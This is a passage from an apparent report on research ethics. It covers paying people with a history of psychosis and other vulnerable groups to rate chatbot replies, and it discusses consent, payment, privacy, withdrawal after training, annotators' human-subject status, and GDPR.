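| Institutions extract testimony | Answered only if the institution acts on it | Partly answered, since the institution still chooses the project | Answered, unless leaders exploit members |
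| Testimony becomes data points | Answered while people are talking, but not if staff reduce it to scores | Participants can decide what to record | Depends on the group's methods |
| Recruitment accepts disputed diagnoses | Depends on the invitation | Depends on the invitation | The group decides who belongs |

Giving people control addresses the most objections, but the Kenyan network has no power over anyone else's chatbot. A company can't give former patients sole control of its product, because other users have claims too. But it could do more than pay a patients' organisation to run tests. It could agree not to launch a police-alert feature until it has publicly answered the organisation's objections.

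Oversampling alone gives nobody this kind of power, because a developer that consults 300 former patients instead of 49 is still only consulting them. But giving power to an organisation raises the problem of representation again. Consumers might object if the developer chose a group that wants to abolish psychiatry, and survivors might object if it chose one that works with hospitals.

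## What do research-ethics rules permit and require?

A university researcher who wants to show disturbing chatbot conversations to former psychiatric patients usually has to justify the plan to an ethics board, but an AI company may not need anyone's approval to do the same. Where research-ethics rules apply, they guard against exploiting vulnerable people because they are easy to recruit, and also against excluding them so that nobody learns what would help them.

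### From exploitation to exclusion

The modern American rules began as a response to exploitation. In 1979 a national commission published the Belmont Report, reproduced by the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) in *Read the Belmont Report*. The report's three principles are respect for persons, beneficence and justice. To assess justice, the commission asked who bears the burdens of research and who gets the benefits. In the 19th and early 20th centuries, researchers mostly experimented on poor ward patients, while private patients got most of the improved care. In the Tuskegee study, researchers left poor Black men with syphilis untreated to see how the disease developed, long after an effective treatment became available. People of every race and class caught syphilis, so the researchers had no scientific reason to choose these men.

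The commission concluded that researchers should not pick people because they are easy to reach or manipulate. If a study is risky and offers participants no treatment, researchers should first ask people who carry fewer burdens, unless the study directly concerns the burdened group's own condition. A developer that wants to oversample former patients would rely on that exception. The exception could justify asking them how a chatbot should answer someone who hears voices, but not recruiting them to rate recipes just because a clinic has their addresses.

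The commission also recognized that protecting people can be disrespectful. Respect seemed to require letting prisoners volunteer for research, but prison conditions might pressure them into studies they would otherwise refuse. The commission called this a dilemma and left it to be settled case by case.

For years, ethics boards saw justice mainly as protecting people from exploitation. *Research Methodology*, an encyclopedia article, describes how this began to change when groups that researchers had excluded as vulnerable asked to be included. The World Medical Association addressed their complaint in 2024 when it revised the Declaration of Helsinki, its code for medical research. In the American Medical Association's *Declaration of Helsinki revised to modernize research ethics standards*, Jack Resneck, who led the revision, reports feedback that excluding vulnerable people by default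 had left "enormous gaps in medical knowledge".

The revised declaration requires researchers to weigh the harms of excluding such people against the harms of including them, and to support and protect those who take part. Research with people in particularly vulnerable situations must still respond to their health needs and offer them some benefit from the results. Researchers must also show either that the research can't be done with a less vulnerable group or that leaving these people out would prolong or worsen their disadvantage.

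The *International Ethical Guidelines for Health-related Research Involving Humans* (2016), from the Council for International Organizations of Medical Sciences (CIOMS), require researchers to include even adults who can't give consent, unless there is a good scientific reason to leave them out. Ethics boards now look for both unfair burdens and unfair exclusion. For example, members who follow *IRB Policy 14.1 Equitable Subject Selection* (2025), from UAMS, a medical university in Arkansas, ask whether a study burdens people who already have enough to bear and whether researchers have overprotected people and so denied them the chance to take part.

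### The American regulations

Federal agencies in the United States share a set of regulations called the Common Rule. eCFR's *Protection of Human Subjects*, part of the government's online code of regulations, gives the text as of June 2026. Before approving a study, an ethics board (institutional review board) must find that the researchers select participants equitably and that the risks are reasonable in relation to the expected benefits and knowledge. If some participants are likely to be vulnerable to coercion or undue influence, the researchers must add safeguards. The regulations list children, prisoners, people with impaired decision-making capacity, and people with little money or education as examples, but leave the choice of safeguards to researchers and boards.

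A comparison in McKendree University's *Vulnerable Populations* shows that an earlier version listed "mentally disabled persons". The new wording refers to people's abilities rather than their diagnoses, so schizophrenia alone no longer puts someone on the list if she makes her own decisions.

The Common Rule protects research participants but does little to protect other people. Under the rule, a review board should not count the possible long-range effects of applying a study's findings among the risks of the research. The board can consider whether rating chatbot replies will upset a former patient, but it is not responsible for the chance that those ratings will train a chatbot that harms other users.

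Prisoners and children have further protections in research that HHS conducts or pays for. *Policy for the Protection of Human Research Subjects* (2024) brought these protections into line with the revised Common Rule. A study of prisoners generally has to concern crime and imprisonment, prisons and the people in them, problems that particularly affect prisoners, or practices likely to improve participants' health or well-being. The review board must include a prisoner or a suitable representative, and taking part must not affect parole. The rewards must not be so attractive, compared with ordinary prison life, that prisoners can no longer weigh the risks. The Finnish prisoners who labelled construction documents earned only a few euros a day, but even that could be attractive in prison. A study of how chatbots should talk to prisoners about their release might qualify under these rules,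 but paying prisoners to rate ordinary chatbot answers probably would not.

For a study of children, researchers normally need a parent's permission and, if the child is old enough, the child's own agreement. Failing to object does not count as agreement. The exemption that spares many adult surveys from full review does not cover surveys of children. Requiring parental permission is awkward for research on chatbots, because a teenager who confides in a chatbot to avoid telling his parents would have to tell them something to take part. Review boards can waive parental permission where it would not protect the children, as with victims of abuse, provided researchers protect them in some other way.

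The regulations have no equivalent part for adults who can't make their own decisions. HHS (2007) asked the public whether the existing rules protected these adults well enough, but nearly 20 years later it still hadn't added one. Boards rely instead on the general requirement for extra safeguards and on the rule that a legally authorised representative must consent for someone who cannot. NIH's *OHSRP Newsletter* (2026) reminds researchers to justify enrolling any vulnerable population and to describe how they will seek agreement from participants with impaired decision-making.

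### Labels and layers

Carol Levine and colleagues argued in 2004 that ethicists and regulators had called so many groups vulnerable that the label covered nearly everyone, so it no longer helped a board decide whom to protect or how. They also thought the label stereotyped all poor people and psychiatric patients as unable to look after their own interests, and distracted boards from the features of a study that make it dangerous. Swarthmore College's *Vulnerable Populations* applies the label broadly. Its list of groups that may need special protection includes pregnant women, racial and ethnic minorities, people with physical disabilities, and anyone who is economically or socially disadvantaged.

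In 2009, the Argentine philosopher Florencia Luna proposed treating vulnerability as layers that a person's situation can add or remove, rather than as a fixed label. In her example, being a woman does not in itself make someone vulnerable, but living in a country that denies women reproductive rights adds a layer, and poverty or illiteracy may add more.

Luna's approach distinguishes between people who share a diagnosis. Suppose two people have experienced psychosis. One has been well for ten years and works as an accountant. Her main risk in a study is that her employer finds out about her history, so she needs strict confidentiality. The other left hospital last month, sleeps on a friend's sofa and depends on the clinic that is recruiting participants. He needs the money, and he may feel unable to refuse the clinic, so someone with no control over his care should invite him. Luna later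 suggested dealing first with layers of vulnerability that set off others. For example, if the accountant's employer learned her history, she might lose her job, and then her health insurance and her home.

CIOMS guideline 15 takes a similar view. It avoids treating entire classes of people as vulnerable and focuses on characteristics such as limited capacity to consent, a subordinate position or living in an institution. Stigma can also make someone vulnerable, because others may be careless with the interests of a person they look down on. But the guideline also lists groups often considered vulnerable, including refugees, homeless people and people with disabilities, and allows special attention to a whole group where evidence supports it.

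Looking for layers of vulnerability takes a review board more work than checking a list of vulnerable groups. A reviewer can see at once that a study involves prisoners, but has to know about participants' housing, work and medical care to find the layers. A short list at least makes a busy board stop and think. But the Common Rule's list covers only vulnerability to coercion or undue influence, and someone could take part entirely freely and still lose her job if the researchers leaked her name. When officials proposed this wording in 2015, Blumenthal-Barby called the idea of vulnerability behind it "curious" in *Human Subjects Research "Vulnerability"*.

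### Paying 200 people with a history of psychosis

Suppose a university team working with a developer wants to pay 200 people with a history of psychosis to rate chatbot replies to messages that express delusions. Psychosis is a state in which people lose touch with what others take to be real, for example by hearing voices. A delusion is a firmly held false belief. In one message, a user writes that the neighbours are reading her thoughts. One reply agrees with her, another flatly contradicts her, and a third asks how frightened she is.

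The team has a good reason to choose this group, because the study concerns their condition and people like them will receive the replies. It has less reason to start with 200 people. The Belmont commission wanted researchers to reduce risks to those that a study needs, so the right number of participants depends on the study's purpose. The team may need only about 30 people to discover objections it has not thought of. It could interview them first, have its staff remove the replies that everyone found appalling, and recruit the other 170 only if it needs to know how common each objection is.

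The team should also check who will benefit. The commission thought it unfair for research to burden groups who were unlikely to benefit from its results. If the developer plans to use the ratings only in an expensive product for companies, the participants would be taking on a burden for other people's benefit.

#### Capacity and supported consent

Under CIOMS guideline 16, researchers should presume that adults can consent unless there is proof that they can't, and a psychiatric diagnosis is not proof. Capacity to consent means being able to understand the relevant information, appreciate what it means for oneself, consider the options and communicate a choice. It can vary from day to day and between tasks, so someone who can't decide about a complicated treatment may still be able to decide whether to spend an hour rating messages.

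The team could ask each volunteer to explain in their own words what they will read, who will use their answers and how to stop taking part. If someone gets it wrong, the researcher can explain again, read the form aloud, invite the volunteer's friend to sit in or come back the next day. Giving everyone the same check avoids singling out people who seem ill. It also catches misunderstandings unrelated to psychosis, such as thinking the chatbot company will provide treatment.

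Some volunteers may still be unable to consent. Under the CIOMS guidelines, a representative could give permission for them, but the researchers would also need the volunteers' own agreement, as far as they can give it, and would normally have to respect a refusal. Because the study offers participants no treatment, the researchers should begin with people who can consent and keep the risk minimal for those who cannot. Most people with a history of psychosis can probably consent on most days, so there would be little reason to recruit anyone during an acute episode.

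People in an acute episode may be the users a chatbot can harm most. The team could ask people who have recovered what they would have wanted the chatbot to write during the episode. A person who is well could also agree in advance to take part during a later episode, as CIOMS suggests for emergency research on conditions that recur. Enrolling people during an episode would be hard to justify here, though, because they can afterwards describe most of what the team needs to know.

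#### Payment

Regulators worry about undue inducement, a payment so large that people take part against their better judgment. Under CIOMS guideline 13, researchers should pay for time and inconvenience, using the local minimum wage as a reference, but not for risk. If the minimum wage is $15 an hour, a participant in three one-hour sessions would receive about $45 plus travel costs. Someone who stops after one session should get $15. Holding back most of the money until the end would pressure people to continue when they want to stop.

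Under this rule, a research participant who reads the most disturbing messages gets the same rate as one who reads mild ones, whereas an employee whose job is unusually unpleasant can reasonably ask for higher pay. CIOMS wants to avoid tempting poor people to take risks for extra pay. But a developer could misuse the rule by paying skilled annotators $50 an hour and former patients $15 for similar judgments, and citing ethics as the reason. CIOMS has little concern about payment in low-risk studies, so the team could pay its usual annotator rate if it keeps the risk low.

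Payments can also reduce participants' means-tested benefits. The Common Rule requires researchers to tell participants, where appropriate, about extra costs that may result from taking part. The team should warn people about lost benefits before they sign the consent form, and could spread the payments out if that would help.

#### Distress from the material

Under the Common Rule, research has minimal risk if the expected harm or discomfort is no greater than what people ordinarily face in daily life or in routine examinations. The general definition does not specify whose daily life. Someone who often has frightening thoughts may feel a lot of discomfort in an ordinary week, but it would be perverse to let researchers frighten him more than other people for that reason. The definition for prisoners avoids this problem by referring to healthy persons, and a review board could use that standard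 for this study.

A reply that agrees with a delusion might alarm a participant who once held the same belief, or might make the belief seem plausible again. Others may have read far worse online and find the task dull. The team can't tell from a diagnosis who will react badly, but it can let people exclude topics before they start. Someone who once believed her neighbours were reading her thoughts could skip replies about mind-reading and rate replies about secret messages on television instead. The team should test the material with a few former patients first, keep sessions short, let participants stop without giving a reason, and have someone each participant already trusts check on them the next day.

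International and American standards differ sharply on what participants are owed if a study harms them. CIOMS guideline 14 entitles participants to free treatment for physical, psychological or social harm from research, regardless of fault, and to compensation for lost wages where appropriate. Under the Common Rule, researchers running a study with more than minimal risk must tell participants whether treatment or compensation is available, but the rule doesn't require them to provide either. They can't ask participants to give up their legal right to sue for negligence.

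Neither standard limits how many disturbing messages a person may read. This matters more for paid annotators than for research participants, because an annotator may do the same task all year, while a participant has three sessions.

#### Privacy of the diagnosis

Everyone who takes part has a history of psychosis, so a list of participants reveals a diagnosis. A clinic or patients' organisation could keep the names and send the developer only a code for each person. It could also make the payments, under a description that wouldn't reveal the study to someone who saw a bank statement. A signed consent form can also expose a participant, so a board can waive the signature if the form would be the only record linking the person to the study and a leak would be the main risk. The researchers must then ask each person whether they want a signed record, and follow their wishes.

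Written explanations are harder to protect than ratings. If a participant writes, "The list sounded like what the nurse asked on the night my sister called the police," the developer learns far more than from a rating, but the sister may recognize exactly who wrote it. CIOMS warns that complete anonymity is increasingly illusory as researchers become better able to match large datasets. The team could remove or change such details and show the participant the edited version.

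Researchers sometimes have to break confidentiality, for example if a participant describes the abuse of a child. The team should explain before the first session what it would report and to whom. This is especially important here because some participants may have joined the study to object to chatbots that report people.

If the messages come from real users, those users have privacy interests too. Someone who typed a delusion into a chatbot probably never expected 200 strangers to read it. The team could instead pay former patients to write realistic messages, which would avoid both the intrusion and the artificial symptoms that language models tend to produce.

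#### Withdrawal after training

The Common Rule gives participants the right to stop at any time without penalty, but does not require researchers to remove answers participants have already given. Under the stricter CIOMS guidelines for data stored in a databank, researchers should destroy or return a person's data and stop using it when that person withdraws consent.

A participant's answers are difficult to withdraw once a model has been trained on them. The developer can delete the person's ratings from its files and leave them out of later training, but to reliably remove their influence from an existing chatbot, it would have to retrain the reward model and then the chatbot without them. If each of the 200 people rates 50 replies, one person's ratings make up half a percent of the total, so retraining might cost a lot and change almost nothing.

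To avoid promising a withdrawal it will not carry out, the team could keep the ratings out of training for 30 days and let participants withdraw them completely during that time. It should explain that afterward it can only remove them from future training. A participant might well want to withdraw later, for instance after learning that the developer has sold the model to a police force. The consent form should therefore name the planned uses, and the developer should ask again before adding a very different one. Rutgers' *AI in Human Subjects Research* (2026) describes a consent guide that the university published in January 2026 to help researchers plan for such questions in studies involving AI.

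If the team keeps participants anonymous by destroying every link between names and answers, the links can't leak, but the team also can't find and delete the answers of someone who withdraws. A clinic that kept the links for 30 days before destroying them would let participants withdraw when withdrawal is most useful.

#### What participants get back

The rules require little here. When appropriate, researchers must tell participants whether they will receive clinically relevant results, but rating chatbot replies seldom produces any. The Common Rule also requires researchers to disclose, where relevant, that tissue samples may be used for commercial profit and whether the donor will share in it. It has no equivalent requirement for opinions, although a developer may profit from those too.

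During the revision of the Declaration of Helsinki, PREPARED, a European research-ethics project, objected to "fleeting visits by a procession of researchers" who come only to collect information from people in hardship. To address this concern, the team could send participants a short account of what they said, which replies the developer changed and which objections it rejected. It could also give them a way to complain if the next version of the chatbot has the same fault. Both steps would cost little compared with recruiting 200 people.

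### When is an annotator a human subject?

All this assumes that the 200 people are research participants, but many people who do similar work are legally just workers. Under the Common Rule, a human subject is a living person "about whom" a researcher obtains information. Kaushik, Lipton and London (2022), in *Resolving the Human Subjects Status of Machine Learning's Crowdworkers*, argue that whether a worker is a human subject depends on the word "about". If researchers ask workers to write seven truths and seven lies, then analyse how lying varies with age and gender, they are studying the workers. Workers hired to mark the nouns and verbs in a text provide information about grammar rather than about themselves.

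Kaushik and colleagues' main argument is that labeling data should have the same status whether a researcher or a crowdworker does it. Researchers often label data themselves, and nobody thinks they are experimenting on themselves when they do. On this view, a crowdworker who does the same task is in effect an extra member of the research team. A rule that covered everyone who supplies information for research would make laboratory colleagues human subjects whenever they helped one another, which Kaushik and colleagues consider absurd.

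Ethics boards disagree about which surveys and interviews the rules cover. One college's board suggests that interviews about cafeteria menus may fall outside the rules because the questions are about a product rather than the person answering. Another university's board applies the rules to any published research that involves surveying or interviewing people. Of 703 language-processing papers from 2015 to 2020 that used crowdworkers, only 14 described a board's review or exemption.

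The symmetry argument works best when annotators copy the designers' judgment, which Coyne calls extension. Deliberate oversampling weakens it. A researcher without psychosis can't stand in for someone recruited because of it, and a team that compares former patients' ratings with other people's is analysing information about the raters. Although a developer could argue that each rating is about a chatbot's answer, like an opinion of a cafeteria menu, it paid extra to recruit these people because their reactions reveal something about people like them.

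The table applies the American rules to four versions of the same project.

| Project | Does the Common Rule require review? |
|---|---|
| A university with a federal grant compares former patients' ratings with other people's | Yes, unless the study qualifies for an exemption |
| The same university hires annotators to label replies and analyses only the replies | Probably not, on Kaushik and colleagues' reading, though some boards would disagree |
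| A university studies anonymous ratings that another team has released | Usually not |
| A company pays for the study and runs it with its own staff | Usually not |

Exemptions can cover even the first project. Surveys and interviews need no full review, even if the questions are upsetting, as long as researchers record the answers so that nobody can readily identify the participants. A separate exemption for harmless "behavioral interventions" doesn't apply if researchers have reason to think participants will find the material offensive or embarrassing. A board would therefore have to decide whether rating replies to delusional messages is only a survey. As Kaushik and colleagues read the rules, a board also has to certify any exemption, so researchers can't declare themselves exempt.

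The third project in the table shows a loophole. One team can collect ratings, analyse only the chatbot's replies and release the data without names. Another team can then use the released data to study the raters without contacting them. If a single team did both, a board would check how it treated the participants, but when the work is split, possibly nobody does. Kaushik and colleagues describe researchers doing something close to this, taking anonymous datasets that others had released and training models to predict which worker had written each passage.

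They propose adding the word "releases" to the definition, so that a team planning to publish data about its workers would need approval before collecting it. That would not stop a team from splitting its work into two private studies, so they also want boards to review a series of related projects together. As of June 2026, the definition still covered only researchers who use, study or analyse the information. In July 2022, SACHRP, a government advisory committee, approved a response on when AI work counts as research on human subjects (SACHRP, 2022). The committee was terminated in March 2025, according to HHS's *SACHRP Committee* page.

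Kaushik and colleagues would leave everyone who is not a human subject to employment law and workplace-safety rules. This is sensible for an employee with a contract and a safety officer, but those laws and rules offer much less to an independent contractor. In the United States, a contractor who reveals a history of psychosis may have no protection from disability discrimination.

### Private companies and European data

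The Common Rule covers research that a federal agency conducts, supports or otherwise regulates. It usually doesn't cover a company that spends its own money to improve its chatbot, however vulnerable the participants are. If anything, the government has been claiming less authority. OHRP, the HHS office that enforces the rules, is revising the agreement that institutions sign with it, partly to clarify that the regulations apply to research HHS conducts or supports. More changes may follow, since PRIM&R, an association of research-oversight professionals, scheduled a September 2026 session of its *Federal Public Policy Briefings* on proposals to reform ethics boards.

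States can go further. Maryland applies the federal rules to all research on human subjects in the state, whoever pays for it. Even there, a company might argue that testing its own product is not research, because the Common Rule defines research as a systematic investigation designed to contribute to generalisable knowledge. That argument would be harder to make if the company published its findings about people with psychosis, so the rules give companies a small reason not to publish.

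Removing names also often takes data outside the American Common Rule, which doesn't cover research using private information if the researcher can't readily identify anyone (Congressional Research Service, 2026). The same report notes that advances in AI have raised new questions about whether this protects people. The regulations require agencies to reconsider what "identifiable" means at least every four years.

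In the European Union, the rules depend on what data a study uses, not on who funds it. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers private companies as well as universities, and it prohibits using data about someone's health unless an exception applies. A list of people recruited for their history of psychosis is health data even if it contains no medical records. A developer would most naturally rely on the exception for explicit consent, which must be specific and freely given. Another exception covers scientific research, but it depends on EU or national legislation and on safeguards such as replacing names with codes.

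The developer still has these duties if it replaces names with codes but can work out who the participants are. Because the data are sensitive and some participants may be vulnerable, the developer would probably also have to assess the risks to participants in writing before it starts. Participants must be able to withdraw consent as easily as they gave it. Withdrawal does not make earlier use of the data unlawful, but participants can usually ask the developer to erase what it still holds, unless erasure would seriously impair the research. The European Data Protection Board, which coordinates national regulators, concluded in December 2024 that regulators have to decide case by case whether a trained model still contains personal data.

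The GDPR would therefore give the 200 participants considerable control over data about their diagnosis, but no ethics board would have to consider whether the messages might distress them or whether $45 is fair. A developer in either place can still submit its protocol to an independent board, and a university partner or a journal may require it to. A company that volunteers for review can choose the board and later drop the safeguards it agreed to, so participants would be safer if the company promised them those safeguards in the consent form.
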